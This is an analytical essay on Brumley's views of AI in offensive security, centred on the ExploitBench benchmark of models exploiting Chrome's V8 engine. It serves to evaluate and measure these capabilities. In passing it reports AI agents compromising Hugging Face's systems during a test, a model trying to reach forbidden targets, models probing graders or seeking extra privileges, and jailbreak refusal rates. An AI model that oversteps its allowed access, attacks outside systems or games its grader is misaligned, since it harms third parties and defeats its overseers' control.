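Human review is also under strain where nobody is racing an attacker minute by minute. In *Needle problem?*, Bugcrowd founder Ellis (2026) writes that AI has increased the number of both useful and useless vulnerability reports tenfold, and that hiring more people will not fix this. If both kinds rise equally, the share of useful reports stays the same, but reviewers have ten times as much to read.

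The best reply Brumley's statements support is to let machines do the testing and leave critical actions to people. A machine can discard reports that lack a working proof and reject candidate patches that break something before a person looks. People can also approve a type of action in advance, such as disconnecting any office laptop that starts encrypting files, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

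This would remove much of the noise, but people would still need to decide what to do about real flaws. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI buries engineering teams in security fixes*, reports that AI tools are flooding maintainers, including those at Google and the widely used program curl, with reports of real vulnerabilities. In part 5, Brumley has a person decide whether to fix each flaw, so more proven flaws mean more decisions for people unless he lets machines approve some repairs.

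Others have proposed ways to decide what to automate. *Security Orchestration and Incident Response* (2017), from Schneier on Security, sets the limit at certainty: "You can only automate what you're certain about." At the 2019 workshop, David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory also considered the consequences of a mistake, according to the National Academies. He would give machines the tasks where confidence is high and the consequences are small, such as spam filtering, and give people those where confidence is low and the consequences are serious. For tasks in between, he would have people and machines work together. Brumley's position is close to Martinez's, because his tests are a way to raise confidence and his exception for critical actions takes account of the consequences.

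But Brumley does not define a critical action, and he gives the human several roles. In the same interview with Pandagle, he has a human watch the agent, answer it before critical actions, and sign off on the task. Signing off on every task is much more work than stepping in only when an agent goes wrong.

The difference matters most when an action is both urgent and drastic. Suppose an agent detects what looks like ransomware spreading toward a hospital's patient records and could take the records system offline. Waiting for approval could lose the records, while acting on a false alarm could interrupt treatment. Brumley's principles don't settle whether the agent should wait. He says people would be responsible either way, but he doesn't say whether that means the employee on duty, the manager who set the agent's limits, or the company that sold it.

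## How dangerous he thinks offensive AI is, and who should have it

Brumley's worry about offensive AI is largely who will be able to use it. He expects criminals to gain abilities that only governments once had, and less skilled attackers to become capable ones. In an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026), he noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was worse at hacking than Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but that far more people could get GPT-5.5 and use it to develop exploits.

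Until now, high prices have kept the best exploits out of most people's reach. In the conference talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026) cited rewards of $10,000 to $100,000 for valuable exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, and black-market prices in the millions. Governments can pay that more easily than ordinary criminals can. Schneier on Security made a similar argument in 2025, predicting that AI would turn rare expertise into a commodity, although the most skilled hackers would probably keep an edge for a while.

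How soon this happens depends on whether models can turn flaws into working attacks on well-defended software. In spring 2026 people disagreed sharply about whether they could. On Bugcrowd's blog, Brumley recalls that one article would call Mythos the end of human application security and the next would call it overhyped. People kept asking for his opinion, and he decided, "let's gather data, not make hype." In May he and Seunghyun Lee, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, released ExploitBench.

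### How ExploitBench works

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Any website can send V8 code to run, so a flaw there may let a malicious page attack its visitors. V8 also has several layers of defense, which make it hard to exploit. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, even though it has already patched them.

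For each flaw, the model received V8's source code, a short description and the patch. This is roughly the position of an attacker who studies a patch to attack people who haven't installed it. The model had 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action, such as running a command. It made three attempts at every flaw, and the researchers counted everything it achieved in any of them.

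They scored 16 capabilities in five tiers. On Bugcrowd's blog, Brumley describes how defenders typically respond to most of them:

| Tier | What the model achieved | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ran the faulty code | None given |
| 4 | Triggered the flaw, usually with a crash | Ask for a fix, without high priority |
| 3 | Gained some control of memory inside V8's sandbox | None given |
| 2 | Gained access to memory outside the sandbox | High priority, but perhaps no emergency update |
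| 1 | Took full control, running code of its choice | Patch immediately |

The sandbox is an inner barrier that limits the damage when an attacker corrupts V8's memory. In the label printer example, a long title that only crashes the program stops the printing until somebody restarts it, while one that gives the attacker full control might let them copy the customer list or install ransomware. The tiers matter because a security team with 50 crashes and time to fix five needs to know which ones could give an attacker that control.

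A low tier doesn't prove that a flaw is harmless, though. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which Mythos eventually got much more out of a flaw than experienced researchers had expected. A team that gave a flaw low priority because one model could only cause a crash with it would need to test it again when a stronger model came out.

Brumley also insists on proof in the scoring, which uses programs instead of a model's judgment. For example, to check whether a model can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader puts a random number there and tests whether the model's code can retrieve it. The grader runs each test three times, rearranging memory between runs, and gives credit only if the code succeeds every time. In the main runs, 429 submissions relied on fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit.

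Even the top tier gives an attacker far less than control over somebody's computer. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in the Anthropic post *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, compare it to taking over one browser tab. The benchmark also leaves out much of what a real attacker has to do, including hiding from security software and coping with an unknown version of the target. Lee and Brumley therefore warn against treating the scores as success rates for real attacks.

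### What the models achieved

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives the leaderboard's results from May, and the paper gives those from its main setup:

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best mean score, out of 16 | 9.90 | 5.51 |
| Full control in any setup, out of 41 | 21 | 2 |
| Full control in the paper's main setup | 18 | 0 |
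| Cost of a full run | $36,428 | $3,075 |

The best mean scores come from runs in which the software automatically reminded a stalled model to keep working. No person was involved, although The Decoder calls these reminders human hints. Mythos did nearly as well without the reminders, scoring 9.55. GPT-5.5 took full control only when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the other seven models never did.

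In the main setup, Mythos cost about $204 per attempt, so its 123 attempts cost roughly $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. Mayhem's exploits for Debian programs had cost about $21 each, but V8 is much closer to the browsers that Loki attacked at Pwn2Own. The $1,400 was also far less than Google's reward. That comparison somewhat favors the model, because the researchers gave it the flaw and the patch. Its costs are also estimates.

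Brumley has reported these results inconsistently. In his launch post, he wrote that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on around half of the flaws, but the paper reports at most two of 41 in any setup. In a later talk, he said Mythos achieved full control on 73% of the flaws (30 of 41) and GPT-5.5 on 68%. The published account of the talk does not explain the change.

The talk may have confused two tiers. *Real exploitation is a ladder*, by Lee and Brumley, includes a June version of the leaderboard on which Mythos escaped the sandbox or got further on exactly 30 flaws, if its runs with and without reminders are combined. But GPT-5.5 got that far on only 10, which is far below 68%. The paper's figures are safer to use. In one of his 2026 lectures, Brumley also called a success rate of 72.4% "nearly 100 times" one of 4.4%, when it is about 16 times.

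### Whether the models had seen the answers

All 41 flaws were public, so the models' training data may have included explanations of them or even exploits. Random checks stop a model from pasting in an address from an article, but not from using a method it memorized. Lee and Brumley say they have not ruled out memorization in every case.

Brumley's best evidence that Mythos can be original is three flaws on which he says it went beyond published work. On one, the model carried out a plan that Lee had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. On another, the researchers knew of no public exploit to copy. However, the June leaderboard lists Mythos as having full control on only the first of the three. The examples show that the model could do original work, but not how many of its 21 complete exploits were original.

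Later results make the question more pressing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench less than four months after the benchmark's release. Because the model might have seen the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which collects OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 39.0% on this test, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, down from 78.5% on ExploitBench.

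Some of that drop may come from models having seen the older flaws, but the newer ones may also be harder. OpenAI describes its new results as how often a model ran attacker-chosen code, a stricter standard than ExploitBench's mean score, which includes credit for partial progress. During the new test, Astra also found two previously unknown V8 vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit. ExploitBench doesn't measure the ability to find flaws, since it gives every model the flaw to exploit.

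### Evidence from other targets

Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine, "I don't want to oversell anything here," and added that models might not do as well against a web application. He had been bolder in the launch post, writing that public models could probably already fully exploit less hardened software. That may well be true of ordinary programs with memory errors, but ExploitBench did not test any.

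*ExploitGym*, a benchmark from UC Berkeley and three other institutions, is much broader. Its 898 known flaws come from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Mythos produced working exploits for 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). These rates are well below Mythos's 18 out of 41, even though Cheng and colleagues say ExploitGym's standard test turned off defenses such as V8's sandbox. The limit of two hours per flaw may partly explain the gap, since Mythos took about two hours on average to escape the sandbox on ExploitBench when it succeeded.

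The two models' scores are also much closer together on ExploitGym. That makes sense if the sandbox was GPT-5.5's main obstacle, and it means defenses can matter a great deal even against an attacker with a capable model. By September, the score OpenAI reported on the same benchmark had risen to 42.4%, for Astra.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. According to the review, earlier tests hid the gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 because both models scored close to the maximum. The review's index relies partly on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so it isn't an independent check on them.

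A full attack usually takes more than one exploit, so planning matters too. Michael Price of the security firm VulnCheck, citing a UK AI Security Institute report on Mythos, told Infosecurity Magazine that models had advanced most in planning. They could write a step-by-step plan, revise it when necessary and carry out an attack in several stages. Price thought this made them more useful to attackers, but he still wasn't very impressed. He expected them to improve by perhaps 1% every month or quarter and to become really good in two to four years.

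Later tests on real products show faster progress than that, but also clear limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, up from its predecessor's 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. It had no success on the most difficult challenges.

Brumley's claim about unskilled attackers has less evidence behind it. His launch post described public models mainly as a way for skilled researchers to work faster. None of these tests compared what novices could do with and without AI.

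### Training models to exploit software

Brumley also works on making models better at hacking. His launch post is partly an advertisement: "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." The company sells AI developers reinforcement learning environments built around real vulnerable software. Some teach a model to find flaws, patch them or notice them in new code, and others teach it to exploit a flaw and take control of the program. Brumley says Bugcrowd supplies some partners with up to 10,000 environments a month, though he doesn't claim full credit for the models' progress.

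When the task is to find flaws, the model submits inputs meant to make a program fail. A grader runs each input and rewards the model according to the result. If every crash earned the same reward, the model could keep triggering the easiest flaw. Brumley's graders therefore count the different flaws the model finds, and penalize inputs that do nothing.

Suppose a program has five known flaws and a model submits four inputs. Two trigger the same flaw, one triggers another, and one does nothing. The model has found two of the five flaws, or 40%, and is penalized for the failed input. If it finds a flaw that nobody knew about, the grader can add it to the list of known flaws.

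Defenders have good reasons to want models trained in this way. A model that can attempt an exploit can help a security team reproduce a reported vulnerability, judge how much harm it could do, and decide how urgently to patch it. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) points out that the abilities attackers will use to break in also let defenders find and patch flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Measuring the danger also requires difficult, realistic tasks. When Anthropic first announced Mythos, it could find no public exploit benchmark hard enough for the model.

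The obvious objection is that training which helps defenders write exploits will also help attackers, and may help them more. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* argues that models learn offense more easily because a computer can easily check whether an exploit worked, while defense has no equally easy test. Brumley makes the same point about offense when he explains why hacking suits reinforcement learning. Patches are harder to check than exploits, so a mixed set of tasks could still improve attack faster than repair. Neither the launch post nor the account of the talk says how many of the environments teach each skill.

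Practice can also cause harm directly. OpenAI reports that AI agents taking the ExploitGym test compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. It later built a simulation of the test with forbidden targets nearby. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An audit of ExploitBench's main runs found 19 cases of models probing the grader or seeking extra privileges, all of which the system blocked.

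To keep models from relying on memory, Bugcrowd builds some environments from newly discovered zero-days. It is unclear from the account of the talk whether the company reports these flaws to the software's maintainers, or waits for a fix before giving them to AI developers. If it doesn't, some models could be practicing on flaws that leave real users exposed, even though Brumley himself argues that the point of finding a flaw first is to fix it.

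Bugcrowd also profits from alarm about AI. That is a reason to check the results, and outsiders can check many of them because Lee and Brumley published the test environments and the public models' transcripts. Outsiders cannot check the Mythos results as easily. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the transcripts to the two researchers, who verified the scores. Anthropic and OpenAI also provided credits for using their models, although the researchers say they did the analysis independently.

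### Access and disclosure

Brumley gives two reasons for withholding the Mythos transcripts. He had signed a confidentiality agreement covering a model that was not yet public, and the transcripts contain new, working exploits. The first reason could lapse, but the second would remain as long as people run unpatched copies of V8. Withholding the transcripts is consistent with his 2008 warning about patches, because a finished exploit would save an attacker even more work than a patch.

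It also prevents other researchers from examining how the most capable model reached its results, including whether it drew on memorized material. A compromise would let a few independent experts read the transcripts under the same confidentiality terms. In his talk, Brumley acknowledged the conflict between making research reproducible and avoiding the release of new weapons, but left open what the disclosure policy should be.

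He has said even less about who should be allowed to use such models. In his paper, launch post, talk and interview with Infosecurity Magazine, he proposes neither regulation nor limits on access. He warns that public models will catch up with restricted ones and urges defenders to prepare. He doesn't conclude in any of these sources that defenders should get early access, though his view that they should automate first might seem to favor it.

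AI companies have had to decide who should have offensive AI anyway. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners, though in May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release of GPT-6 Astra in September, but the company initially reserved the model's advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can try many times.

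Such limits can give defenders a head start, but they cover only the models a company controls. According to Schneier on Security, open-source models are also getting very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't check who is using it or take it back.
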